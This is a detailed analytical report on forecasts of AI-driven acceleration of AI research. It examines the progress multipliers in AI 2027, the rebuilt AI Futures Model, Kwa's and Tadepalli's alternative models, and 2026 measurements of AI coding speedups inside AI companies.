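After five years, a company without AI has increased its total effort 32-fold, adding 31 times the original amount. The company with AI adds twice as much, 62, for a total of 63. That is just under six doublings, so it has gained only one extra year of progress rather than five. At first it progresses twice as fast as the company without AI, but by the fifth year it is only about 2% faster.

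The multiplier, as AI 2027 defines it, would still be 2 throughout. Human researchers continuing from the same point without AI would progress half as fast, because the easier discoveries would already have been made. Progress can therefore be almost ordinary even when the multiplier is high. To keep research accelerating, AI's contribution has to keep growing, and the interpolation was supposed to estimate how fast it grows.

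The team doesn't say how much of the two years comes from each cause. The earlier corrections to the simpler method, 13 months for diminishing returns and nine for the bug, add up to almost two years even without counting the remaining optimism in the intended curve. The effects probably overlap, since diminishing returns take less away from a smaller speedup.

Partly because of these corrections, Lifland moved his median forecast for an AI as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The team wrote in December that better modelling had changed their views more than new evidence about AI had. By 2026, they had added a way to forecast automated coding from the trend in how much AI speeds up coding, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*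 (2026).

Neither error has much effect on the takeoff forecast. Its human-only times already allow for research getting harder, and subtracting 1 makes little difference to large multipliers. Halfway from 5 to 25, the formula gives 10.8 with the subtraction and 11.2 without it. Correcting the errors postponed the expected start of takeoff by about two years, but gave little reason to change the estimate of how long takeoff would last.

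## December 2025: the rebuilt model and its slower takeoff

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland chose the multiplier for each milestone in advance. Their team's AI Futures Model, published in December, calculates the multiplier at every point from the company's coding labour, experiment compute and research taste. This one model now covers both the years before takeoff and takeoff itself, and it has the company adding chips throughout. Its median takeoff is slower than in the April forecast. Takeoff also starts later, largely because AI helps less before the superhuman coder arrives.

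### From research inputs to a multiplier

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, spent about an hour with the team and then posted a summary of the model in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. In outline, it repeats this cycle:

1. Training compute times software efficiency gives effective compute, which stands for how capable the company's AI is.
2. Effective compute determines what share of coding tasks AI can do. The company divides its human and AI coders among the tasks as productively as it can, but fast work on one task does little to make up for slow work on another.
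3. Coding labour and experiment compute determine how fast the company gets through experiments. The elasticity of substitution between them is about 0.87, which is within Davidson's range of 0.83 to 1.
4. Experiments times research taste gives research effort.
5. Research effort improves software efficiency, which raises effective compute.

The last step follows the formula

d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1 − *β*) × *T* × *X*,

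where *S* is software efficiency, *T* is taste, *X* is the rate of experiments and *β* is how quickly further improvements get harder to find. The progress multiplier is therefore *T* × *X* with AI's help divided by *T* × *X* without it. Both versions of the company start from the same software, so the difficulty of finding improvements cancels out. With Lifland's median inputs, the multiplier was 1.1 when the model came out.

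The model gives the median researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7. AIs replace any researchers with worse taste than theirs, and the company's taste is the average after these replacements. By this report's calculation, an AI with the median researcher's taste would raise that average by about 12%, while an AI as good as the best researcher would raise it 3.4-fold. Taste therefore adds little to the multiplier until AI has better taste than most of the researchers.

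### Three stages and lower bars

In the first stage, AI takes over coding. The team extends METR's trend in time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need, then assumes that the share of coding tasks AI can do reaches 100% at that level of compute.

In the second stage, AI's research taste catches up with the best human's. This happens faster if automated coding has sped up research a lot, if AI's taste is already good when coding is automated, or if taste improves quickly as AI becomes more capable. With Kokotajlo's inputs, AI makes coding about 10 times faster in May 2030 and by then has the taste of a median researcher at an AI company.

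In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. This takes months in some of the AI Futures Project's simulations. In others, the acceleration fades and the company needs more chips to reach superintelligence.

The team also changed the milestones, in some cases while keeping the old names.

| Milestone | April 2025 | December 2025 |
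|---|---|---|
| Full automation of coding | Superhuman coder: 30 times as many coders as there are researchers, each 30 times faster than the best | Automated coder: as productive alone as the whole human coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same 30-times requirements for the best researcher's whole job | The best researcher's taste, plus everything an automated coder can do |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Above the best researcher by twice the gap between best and median, as a ratio | The same gap, in standard deviations of taste |
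| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | None | At least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Above the best human by twice the gap between best and median professional, at every cognitive task | The same gap, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The old multiplier of 25 does not apply to the new superhuman AI researcher. In the survey chain behind the 25, making the workers 30 times faster contributed a factor of 7, and having 30 times as many of them contributed a factor of 3. An AI can now reach the milestone without either advantage. In practice, a company that had automated coding would probably have far more coding labour than its old staff could supply, so the multiplier at this milestone would vary between simulations.

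The distance to the superintelligent AI researcher has changed less. The best researcher is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so the AI has to be 9.3 above it. If each further 3.1 standard deviations multiplies taste by 3.7, the AI has about 14 times the best researcher's taste, compared with about 10 times in the old forecast. (The new model also makes further gains in taste smaller as AI approaches the limits of intelligence, so the actual figure would be somewhat lower.)

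### Whether each doubling takes less time than the last

The team uses *b* to describe how sharply progress accelerates. It is the time the multiplier takes to double divided by the time its previous doubling took. If the first doubling takes a year and *b* is 0.7, the second takes about eight months and the third about six.

The old forecast's *r* implies a value for *b*. Each doubling of research ability multiplies the total effort so far by 2^(1/*r*), so it takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the last. But the AIs now do research twice as fast, which halves the time, so

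*b* = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

The old forecast's values for *r*, 2.77 and 1.56, give a *b* of 0.64 and 0.78.

The next table shows how *b* affects the total time for several doublings, as a multiple of the time the first one takes.

| *b* | 3 doublings (8-fold) | 6 doublings (64-fold) | 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
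| 1.2 | 3.6 | 9.9 | 26 |

The multiplier has to double a little over six times to rise from its old value of 25 to 2,000. With a *b* of 1.2, those doublings would take more than three times as long as with a *b* of 0.7, even if the first doubling took the same time in both cases.

The new model has several sources of progress, so the team calculates *b* for taste alone, assuming that AI does all the research and that the company adds no chips and gets no further help from better coding. They also ignore the limits of intelligence. If doublings still speed up under those conditions, they call it a taste-only singularity. The median value is

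*b* = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2,

so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last, and taste alone does not make progress accelerate.

In the notation of Kwa's summary, 0.315 is *β*, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, and 0.248 is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. When software efficiency doubles, harder ideas slow progress by about 20% and better taste speeds it up by about 19%, for a net slowdown of about 5%. Taste takes about four doublings of software efficiency to double once, and over that span the slowdown adds up to the 20% in the team's figure.

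In the median case, the equivalent *r* is 0.248/0.315, or 0.79, below the threshold of 1 for acceleration. Taste would have to improve only 27% faster with effective compute to reach that threshold, but 2.6 times faster to give the *b* of about 0.7 assumed in the April forecast.

With Lifland's inputs, improvements in taste alone make each doubling faster than the last in 38% of simulations. In 17%, *b* is below 0.7, which makes the acceleration at least as strong as in the old forecast. Among the simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35% have a lower *b* than the old forecast. The team linked the inputs so that AI that improves quickly at coding also tends to improve quickly at taste.

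### Why the estimate fell

The AI Futures Project calculates *b* from how much better the best researcher's taste is than the median researcher's, how quickly AI's taste improves with effective compute, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. The team had already estimated the first in April, and they consider their new value for the third fairly aggressive. They conclude that most of the change comes from slower improvement in AI's taste.

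In the old forecast, this followed from the guess about human-only time. For the new model, the team measured how quickly AI had moved from the lower to the upper end of the human range in a variety of other skills.

This is an improvement, because the historical record could have shown that the old guess was right. But it helps only if research taste behaves like the other skills. Taste may be harder to train than most of them, because AI can learn chess from millions of positions, while the result of a large training run may take weeks to arrive and still be hard to interpret. If so, the new estimate is too high. It could also be too low, since nobody had tried very hard to train taste, and companies that had automated coding would have a strong reason to start.

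### How more chips help

In the new model, extra chips let the company run more experiments and train more capable AIs with better research taste.

Using the median figures and counting only the effect on taste, software efficiency would keep doubling without slowing down if training compute doubled once for every 3.7 doublings of efficiency. A company could plausibly add compute that fast at ordinary rates of progress. But if software efficiency doubled every week, new chips could not arrive quickly enough to matter. More compute therefore makes the most difference to takeoffs that would otherwise be slow.

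This helps explain why slower improvement in taste doesn't reduce the chance of a fast takeoff as much as it might seem. In 38% of simulations, the new model gets from a superhuman coder to superintelligence at least as quickly as the old forecast's median, even though only 17% have a *b* as low as the old one. (The share with any taste-only acceleration is also 38%, but this is a coincidence.) The new model also predicts fewer extremely slow takeoffs. The team thinks this is mainly because of growth in compute, but calls its investigation shallow.

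Because compute matters, the length of takeoff also depends on when it starts. Kwa noticed that changing how quickly time horizons grow, which should only affect the first stage, lengthened the time from automated coder to superintelligence from 2.7 years to over 4. One of the model's authors tested this by delaying the automated coder to about the same date in two different ways. Takeoff lasted four years and two months both times. The author's explanation was that the model expects compute to grow more slowly by the 2040s, so a takeoff that starts then gets less help from new chips. (The author later added that the change could also affect how efficiently AI codes at the start of takeoff.)

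### The authors' own expectations

Lifland and Kokotajlo both expect a faster takeoff than their model predicts. With Lifland's inputs, the model's median time from an automated coder to superintelligence is about five years. According to Kwa's summary, Lifland's own median is two years and Kokotajlo's is one and a half.

| From automated coder to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's overall view |
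|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Under 3 years | 43% | 60% |

The 26% is lower than the 38% above partly because an automated coder is easier to achieve than a superhuman coder, so more progress is needed to get from there to superintelligence.

Lifland made the adjustment mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on the supply of chips. AI could design better chips, help factories produce more of them and speed up the rest of the economy. Those gains would take longer to arrive than better software, but he thinks a year might be enough for them to make a substantial difference. They would matter most in simulations where taste doesn't set off an acceleration by itself, so he raises the three-year probability much more than the one-year probability. He also thinks companies with a vast supply of AI labour would switch to research that needs less compute. He expects unknown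 mistakes in the model to mean a slower takeoff than it forecasts, but gives more weight to the reasons for a faster one.

Kokotajlo largely agrees with Lifland. He calls the rebuilt model the best available one of how automating AI research would play out, but he trusts it less on how fast takeoff would be than on when it would start. He questions the prediction that a later takeoff would be slower. If automated coding takes many years to arrive, companies will have accumulated enormous numbers of chips by then, and the first methods that work will probably use them inefficiently. AIs could then make huge gains just by fixing the inefficiencies.

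The reasons for expecting more chips and cheaper research are plausible, but the authors make the adjustments by judgement, so much of the two-year median comes from outside the model. Three months after the release, the AI Futures Project had moved towards shorter timelines.

### Doubts about the measure of taste

In the sensitivity analysis that Kwa summarises in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the length of takeoff depends strongly on how quickly taste improves with effective compute. Several other inputs could also lengthen the time from automated coder to superintelligence to more than six and a half years, including the gap between median and top researchers, the effect of having a tenth of the experiment compute, and the pace of research with unlimited coding labour.

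The team's 90% interval for that last quantity runs from 2 to 201 times the normal pace. AIs with the best researcher's taste would raise a company's average taste 3.4-fold. If the company also had unlimited coding labour, the multiplier would be between about 7 and 680. Such a company is close to the April definition of a superhuman AI researcher, whose multiplier of 25 lies well inside that range. The rebuilt model is more explicit about how coding and compute interact, but the size of the speedup remains almost as uncertain as before.

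Kwa also wasn't sure that taste could keep growing exponentially so far beyond the human range. He wrote that somebody nine standard deviations above the median may or may not find research ideas that are 50 times better. The model places the superintelligent AI researcher almost exactly there. One of the authors replied with a survey of 12 people, whose answers implied that each standard deviation is worth about as much near the top of the human range as in the middle. The author advised taking this with "a huge grain of salt". Like the earlier survey of eight friends, the survey can't cover anything above the best human.

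Kwa also objects that the model averages everybody's taste, although a few top researchers may set the direction for the whole company. If so, an AI better than most of the staff but worse than those few would help less than the model predicts, and one that surpassed them would help more. The authors had intended to change the averaging but ran out of time.

Another commenter questioned whether taste is a general ability. On this view, researchers acquire taste by seeing how experiments turn out, and it goes out of date as the field moves to new methods and larger models. An AI could get a head start from textbooks and expert interviews, but would then need a steady supply of experiments to keep its taste current. The model instead makes taste depend only on effective compute.

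If the commenter is right, scarce experiment compute would slow progress by limiting both the number of experiments and what AIs learn about choosing them. How much this matters depends on how long research taste stays useful in a changing field and how much an AI can learn from each result. The commenter thought both factors were central to the question, and the model includes neither separately.

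Kwa also asked why the model assumes fixed shares of compute for training, experiments and running AI coders, when a company could choose the best division. One author replied that they had not prioritised this and that the best division was hard to define. For example, a company that only wanted the most capable AI possible on 31 December would use all its compute for experiments in the first part of the year and for training in the rest. A company that could redirect its chips during takeoff would probably progress faster than in the model, though by an unknown amount.

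### Kwa's simpler model

Kwa thought the AI Futures Model had too many parts for outsiders to judge. His *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) presents an alternative with 8 inputs instead of 33. It leaves out time horizons because one assumption about how fast they grow can move the AI Futures Model's forecast for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

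In Kwa's model, *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. AI does these tasks so quickly that they never delay the research, and all the human researchers move to the remaining tasks. This multiplies the effective workforce by 1/(1 − *f*), as in Amdahl's law. AI never automates every task, and the model doesn't treat research taste as a separate factor.

Kwa estimates that AI could already do 25 to 50% of the work in January 2026. His median date for 99% automation is in 2032, and he expects research output to reach 300 to 3,000 times today's level by 2035. He concludes that existing trends could produce extremely powerful AI within about a decade even without full automation or superhuman taste.

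Those large numbers are not progress multipliers in the AI 2027 sense, because they include growth in compute and human staff. With those held fixed, the multiplier is

*multiplier* = (1/(1 − *f*))^*λ*,

where *λ* is again the exponent for extra workers. Kwa's ranges put *λ* between about 0.1 and 0.35. At 99% automation, the multiplier would therefore be between 1.6 and 5. Even with the highest *λ*, it would reach 25 only at about 99.99% automation. Most of the growth in research output comes from more chips.

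This agrees with the old multiplier of 5 only under generous assumptions, and it doesn't support the later multipliers. But Kwa deliberately chose conservative assumptions, and he presents the model as a forecast of when automation will arrive, not of takeoff. He writes that takeoff could be faster than his model implies if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient, an effect the AI Futures Model tries to estimate.

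METR also reports that Lifland disagrees with an assumption in Kwa's model, in which enough compute could speed up research without limit even if the company hired nobody. Lifland finds this implausible. Kwa replied that with infinite compute, developers might reach superintelligence in days or weeks and then make discoveries that would otherwise take humans billions of years. He added that this assumption hardly affects his results, because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the relevant period. An AI Futures Model co-author objected that this isn't true of their model, where AI can fully automate coding and the supply of coding labour can grow much more.

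The same author thought Kwa's model was implausibly confident that 99% automation would arrive before 2040, and Kwa agreed that his overall views were less certain than the model's output. The two also disagreed about whether direct measurements of how much AI speeds up work would give more precise forecasts than time horizons. The author doubted that they would, but agreed after talking to Kwa that such measurements could plausibly be better by the end of 2026. Kokotajlo had already written that he would much rather extrapolate a trend in coding speedups if good data existed.

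### Separate conditions for efficiency and capability

In October 2026, Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, used data on recent AI progress to test whether research could accelerate without more chips or staff. His paper *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute.

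AI's efficiency and the range of tasks it can do both have to improve quickly enough. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks it can't do hold up everything else. If it only learns new tasks, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour across more tasks.

Tadepalli's condition for efficiency compares its growth with the growth of research labour:

*r*ᴇ = 0.92/0.86 = 1.07.

The two growth rates are annual and on a logarithmic scale. Each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times more efficient, just above the twofold gain needed to keep progress from slowing.

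For capability, he combines METR's time horizon data with the lengths of METR's tasks. He estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still requires humans. After removing the part of the trend that comes from more training compute, he gets a value of 3.45, well above the required 1.

This second result depends partly on how well progress on some tasks can make up for slow progress on others. The next table compares the elasticities in the three models, using Tadepalli's formula to show how much effective research labour could grow if AI did its share of the tasks instantly.

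| Share of tasks AI can do | Kwa (elasticity 0) | AI Futures Model, coding only (0.33) | Tadepalli (0.61) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 32 | about 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 1,000 | about 130,000 |

These are limits on the labour available, before any losses from working in parallel or waiting for experiments. They differ so much that the percentage of tasks AI can do is a poor guide to the multiplier. With Kwa's elasticity of 0, Tadepalli's value for capability would fall from 3.45 to about 1.35, which is still enough for acceleration.

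When Tadepalli varies all his inputs, both conditions hold in 49% of cases. He warns against treating this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too weak and come from years before AI did much of the research. Efficiency is the lower of the two values in 80% of cases, so he considers it the more likely bottleneck. Estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by an order of magnitude. None of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth accelerate, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

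The 49% and the AI Futures Model's 38% measure different things. Tadepalli leaves out superhuman taste, the only source of improvement that the 38% counts. He also leaves out experiment compute, and a shortage of it could prevent acceleration even if both of his conditions hold. A company that improved both its AIs' taste and their efficiency would be more likely to accelerate than one that improved only one, provided it could still run enough experiments.

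## Speedups measured inside AI companies against the assumed values

The AI 2027 story assumes that AI makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times faster in early 2026 and 3 times faster by January 2027. AI companies and outside researchers published many related figures during 2026, such as an eightfold rise in code or a fourfold gain in productivity, but most of them measure something other than algorithmic progress.

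If AI lets an engineer write code eight times faster, how much more code she produces depends on whether she now spends more or less of her day coding. Her research as a whole speeds up by less than eight times because she also has to plan experiments and interpret the results. The progress multiplier refers only to the speedup in the company's algorithmic progress, which is smaller still because research needs chips as well as people.

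### The trial that METR could no longer run

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which open-source developers could use AI on some tasks but not on others. According to a July 2026 note by Kwa, AI slowed the developers down by about 20%, but they thought it had made them about 20% faster. The result is too old to apply to the tools of 2026, but it is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

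METR couldn't simply repeat the trial. Kwa writes that AI now helps developers so much that they are unwilling to give it up for a study. If they held back the tasks they most wanted AI for, a trial would probably underestimate the speedup. Many developers also run AI agents on several tasks at once, which makes time per task a poor measure, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). METR is looking at alternatives, such as automated analysis of coding agent transcripts.

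Technical workers surveyed by METR said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Anthropic's staff gave a median estimate of 4 times in March 2026. The developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their real gain would be about 2.7 times. But the error may have changed, because people have had much more practice with AI since the trial.

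### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic also measures how much code its contributors merge into the company's shared codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor merged 8 times as much per day as in 2021–2024. In his note, Kwa estimates what this implies for researchers' productivity. The assumptions and conclusion are his own, and others at METR disagree with them.

Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI helps with nothing else, and that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In his simplest model, productivity is the growth in code raised to the power of coding's share of the time:

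8^0.5 ≈ 2.83.

This is more than the twofold limit Amdahl's law would set if the other half of the work got no faster. But researchers who kept to a fixed list of tasks would need only twice as much code. Anthropic's researchers are writing eight times as much, so they must have found other uses for the rest, such as tools and analyses they would once have skipped. Kwa's estimate therefore depends on how useful the extra code is.

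It depends much less on how easily code can replace the rest of a researcher's work. Kwa tried a range of elasticities of substitution between the two, keeping the eightfold rise in code fixed.

| Elasticity between code and other work | Speedup in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

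At an elasticity of 0.5, researchers have moved most of their time away from coding, so coding must have become very fast for them to produce eight times as much code. At an elasticity of 2, they code for most of the day, so a smaller speedup is enough. The differences in coding time and speedup nearly cancel, so productivity stays within 3% of 2.83. METR's interactive chart *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* illustrates this. The result is partly a coincidence, because the differences cancel best when code output has risen about 7.4-fold.

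The coding speedup, by contrast, could be anywhere from 5x to 23x. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how much time its researchers now spend coding. Kwa rules out elasticities much below 0.5. At 0.3, for example, coding would have to be 114 times faster, and researchers would spend only 3.5% of their time on it.

### Why the gain could be smaller

AI probably helps less with high-stakes code, where mistakes do more harm. Kwa models this by assuming that if AI makes low-stakes coding 8 times faster, it makes high-stakes coding only twice as fast (the cube root of 8). This lowers the estimated researcher productivity multiplier to between 2.33 and 2.66, depending on how much of the old coding work was low-stakes.

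AI also tends to write longer code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who used AI added an estimated 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines per task. The range is wide because only ten developers had finished tasks both with and without AI. Dividing the eightfold rise in code by the central estimate of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise. For that rise, the model with high- and low-stakes code gives a productivity of 1.84 to 2.08.

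Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Code per contributor rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of it, to 5.8 times in early 2026. He thinks the newer models are not much more verbose than the ones they replaced, so most of the later growth should be real.

Some of the extra code may have little value, though. Kwa says his colleagues at METR now build things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks. Researchers may also code more than is good for their research because coding has become more fun. Both problems undermine the assumption that researchers divide their time as productively as possible, and line counts alone don't show how serious they are.

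Other considerations would raise the 2.83 figure. For example, it would become 3.22 if AI also made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times faster. Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and he thinks the figure is probably above 2.

### From researchers to algorithms

To convert productivity into research speed, Kwa uses a rule from Greenblatt in which the pace of research is proportional to

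*labour*^0.55 × *compute*^0.45,

where labour means how fast the researchers work. With compute fixed, researchers who are 2.83 times as productive make research 1.77 times faster. For research to go twice as fast, they would have to be about 3.5 times as productive, which Kwa thinks could happen by about mid-2027.

Greenblatt's exponent is a judgement, but it suits this comparison because it is close to the one in the AI 2027 takeoff forecast. With his exponent, a staff working 30 times faster would speed up research by a factor of 6.5, while Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated a factor of 7.

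The next table applies the simplest version of both formulas to each quarter. The last column first divides the growth in code by 1.83 to adjust for longer code.

| Quarter | Code per contributor | Researcher productivity | Research speed | Research speed, allowing for longer code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Early 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

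The story's multiplier for early 2026 is 1.5, between the table's two estimates of 1.6 and 1.4. If AI's contribution then grows smoothly, the story's multiplier would be about 1.7 in the second quarter, again between the table's two estimates for that period. On this evidence, Anthropic was roughly on the AI 2027 schedule or slightly behind it. But the evidence is indirect, and converting an eightfold rise in code into a speedup of less than 2 takes several steps that nobody has checked.

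The rebuilt AI Futures Model gave a lower figure of 1.1 with Lifland's inputs in December 2025. That matches the table's lower estimate for late 2025 but is well below the 1.5 that the story assumes soon afterwards.

In the April 2026 system card (a safety report) for its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that the speedup from AI in its overall pace of progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling. Kwa points out that this is compatible with his estimate, since researchers could be more than twice as productive without research going twice as fast. Anthropic hasn't published its method, so outsiders can't tell how far short of doubling the speedup was.

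Anthropic's threshold may also be higher than a multiplier of 2. If the "overall pace" includes progress from added chips, and algorithms supply half of normal progress, then doubling the overall pace requires a multiplier of 3. By Greenblatt's rule, researchers would have to be more than 7 times as productive to reach that multiplier.

More chips can also speed up research without raising the multiplier. Kwa gives the example of a company whose compute grows eightfold in two years while its researchers become 3.5 times as productive. Its research would go about 5 times faster, but AI's help would account for only a factor of 2. An outsider who saw the fivefold speedup could easily mistake it for the multiplier of a superhuman coder.

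### How much of the work AI does

Companies also publish the share of their work that AI does. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues. This share doesn't measure how much faster anyone works, because AI could write most of the code at a company that produced no more code than before.

The 80% figure is also hard to reconcile with the eightfold rise. If people still wrote a fifth of the code, each contributor would be writing 1.6 times as much by hand as before AI. More likely, AI's true share is closer to 90% or more, or the two figures measure different things.

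Anthropic's other index covers research and development as a whole. Between March and August 2026, the share of this work that Claude "leads", meaning that it completes the work with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% to 26%. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If Claude did its 26% instantly, the company's effective research labour would be multiplied by 1.35 to 2.2, under the range of elasticities in the models by Kwa, the AI Futures Project and Tadepalli. The total gain could be larger, because the index leaves out Claude's help with the other 74%.

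In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This figure measures an input to research, but the growth suggests that OpenAI finds AI coding useful. OpenAI didn't publish the share itself, which could have risen, for example, from 0.1% to 10% or from 0.01% to 1%.

Cunningham and colleagues write that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but often fail at complex debugging. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. AI is much faster when it succeeds, so it could greatly speed up some tasks even if it usually fails at others. But the tasks it fails could delay the rest, as Newman argued.

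### Whether the gains can sustain themselves

A speedup of 1.5 or 2 doesn't show whether progress would keep accelerating without new chips or staff. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for that at a 15% gain in research productivity per point on Epoch's capabilities index. They base this on estimates that companies triple the efficiency of their algorithms each year while also tripling their research inputs. For AI to replace that growth in inputs, each tripling of efficiency would have to produce models that triple the research effort.

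Tripling efficiency raises a model's score by about 7 points, which gives the 15%. Their 9% estimate of the actual gain assumes that researchers became 4 times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, while the company's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8.

The 9% is a high estimate because researchers are only one input to research. Applying Greenblatt's rule to their fourfold gain gives a research speedup of 2.1, or about 5% per point. Starting from Kwa's figure of 2.83 instead gives under 4%. By this measure, the gains would have to be three or four times larger to sustain an acceleration.

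But the threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that algorithms become ten times more efficient each year. With research inputs still tripling each year, the threshold would be about 7%, below the 9% and not far above the 5%. OpenAI's growing spending on AI coders could instead put the threshold above 15%, because inputs have been growing faster than threefold a year if those coders already do a substantial part of the research.

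An average since February 2025 could also understate what the newest models add. Cunningham and colleagues point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues write that the gains haven't reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent evidence.

Chan and colleagues also estimate how progress might speed up after AI takes over all AI research. Using data from three areas of the field, they calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the doubling time started at 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half.

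Their calculation leaves out limits on compute and data. It also uses an exponent of 1.4 for extra researchers, so doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times faster, with no penalty for working in parallel. With Davidson and Houlden's exponent of 0.3 and the same value of *r*, the tenfold speedup would take about six years. Measuring how much AI helps today's researchers can't show which exponent is right, because the workforce would grow far beyond anything in the data.

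### What the forecasters changed

The AI Futures Project used the new evidence mainly to revise when takeoff would begin. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. They also updated their estimate of how much AI currently helps with coding. Kokotajlo changed some of his takeoff inputs too, which the update describes as a minor change that makes his predictions slightly faster.

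In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead added methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that use trends in coding speedups and company revenue to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. In the model, AI's contribution (the speedup minus 1) grows roughly exponentially while AI is still far from automating all coding. Lifland had intended to subtract 1 in the 2025 model too, but the code left that step out.

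The contribution doubles faster as AI gets closer to automating all coding. AI Futures Project also now calculates the size of the coding speedup at that point from the rest of the model instead of choosing it in advance. These are improvements, but they concern coding speed, and getting from coding speed to the progress multiplier takes several more steps.

In the AXRP interview, which came out in August 2026 but apparently dates from before the April update, Lifland gave the same median of two years from an automated coder to superintelligence, with about a 20% chance of ten years or more. His median for the shorter step to an AI that beats top experts at nearly all mental work was 1.25 years. The 2025 forecast had a median of 13 months for the whole takeoff.

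The project's expected start date may have moved earlier again since then. In November 2026, AI Futures Project published another update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An earlier start would bring the first milestone closer to the story's date of March 2027, but it wouldn't by itself increase the multiplier at that milestone.

### How far the data can test the later multipliers

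The takeoff forecast assumes that superhuman coders would make coding about 100 times faster. With a coding speedup that large, the research speedup given by combining Kwa's model with Greenblatt's rule depends heavily on the elasticity between code and other work. Research would go 1.9 times faster at an elasticity of 0.5, 3.5 times faster at 1, and 8.6 times faster at 2.

All three elasticities fit Anthropic's eightfold rise in code almost equally well. The data therefore can't distinguish a superhuman coder's multiplier of 2 from one of 5 or more. Data on how researchers divide their time would help, since they would now spend 17%, 50% or 83% of it coding, depending on the elasticity.

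The multipliers of 25 and 250 are further from being reached, because they assume that AI does all the research and has at least the taste of the best human researcher. Even unlimited coding would not be enough to reach them in the AI Futures Model. Lifland told AXRP he thought unlimited coding would speed up research about 15 times if research taste stayed at today's level.

Anthropic wrote in its April system card that AI was speeding up engineering much more than research judgement. It has also compared Claude with its own researchers at making research decisions. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. This is the most relevant evidence so far on research taste, but the win rate doesn't measure how much better the AI's choices were. They could have been only slightly better,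 or a few could have been enormously better.

Lifland thinks the most important unknown for a fast takeoff is how quickly AI's taste improves. He told AXRP that essentially nobody had studied this publicly, and suggested testing how well AIs predict experiment results.

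## How much the leader's advantage depends on each multiplier

Nobody can yet measure a multiplier of 25 or 250, but the formula for the length of each step shows how much an error in either would matter. The table, calculated for this report, shows the effect of halving the multipliers while leaving the human-only times unchanged. The last two columns describe a rival that is three months behind when the leader reaches superintelligence.

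| Multiplier halved | Takeoff (years) | Change | Rival's multiplier | Gap (human-only years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | | 67 | 106 |
| Superhuman coder (5 to 2.5) | 1.08 | +27% | 67 | 106 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (25 to 12.5) | 1.17 | +36% | 55 | 105 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (250 to 125) | 1.03 | +21% | 128 | 94 |
| Artificial superintelligence (2,000 to 1,000) | 0.90 | +5% | 107 | 102 |
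| All four | 1.71 | +100% | 155 | 85 |

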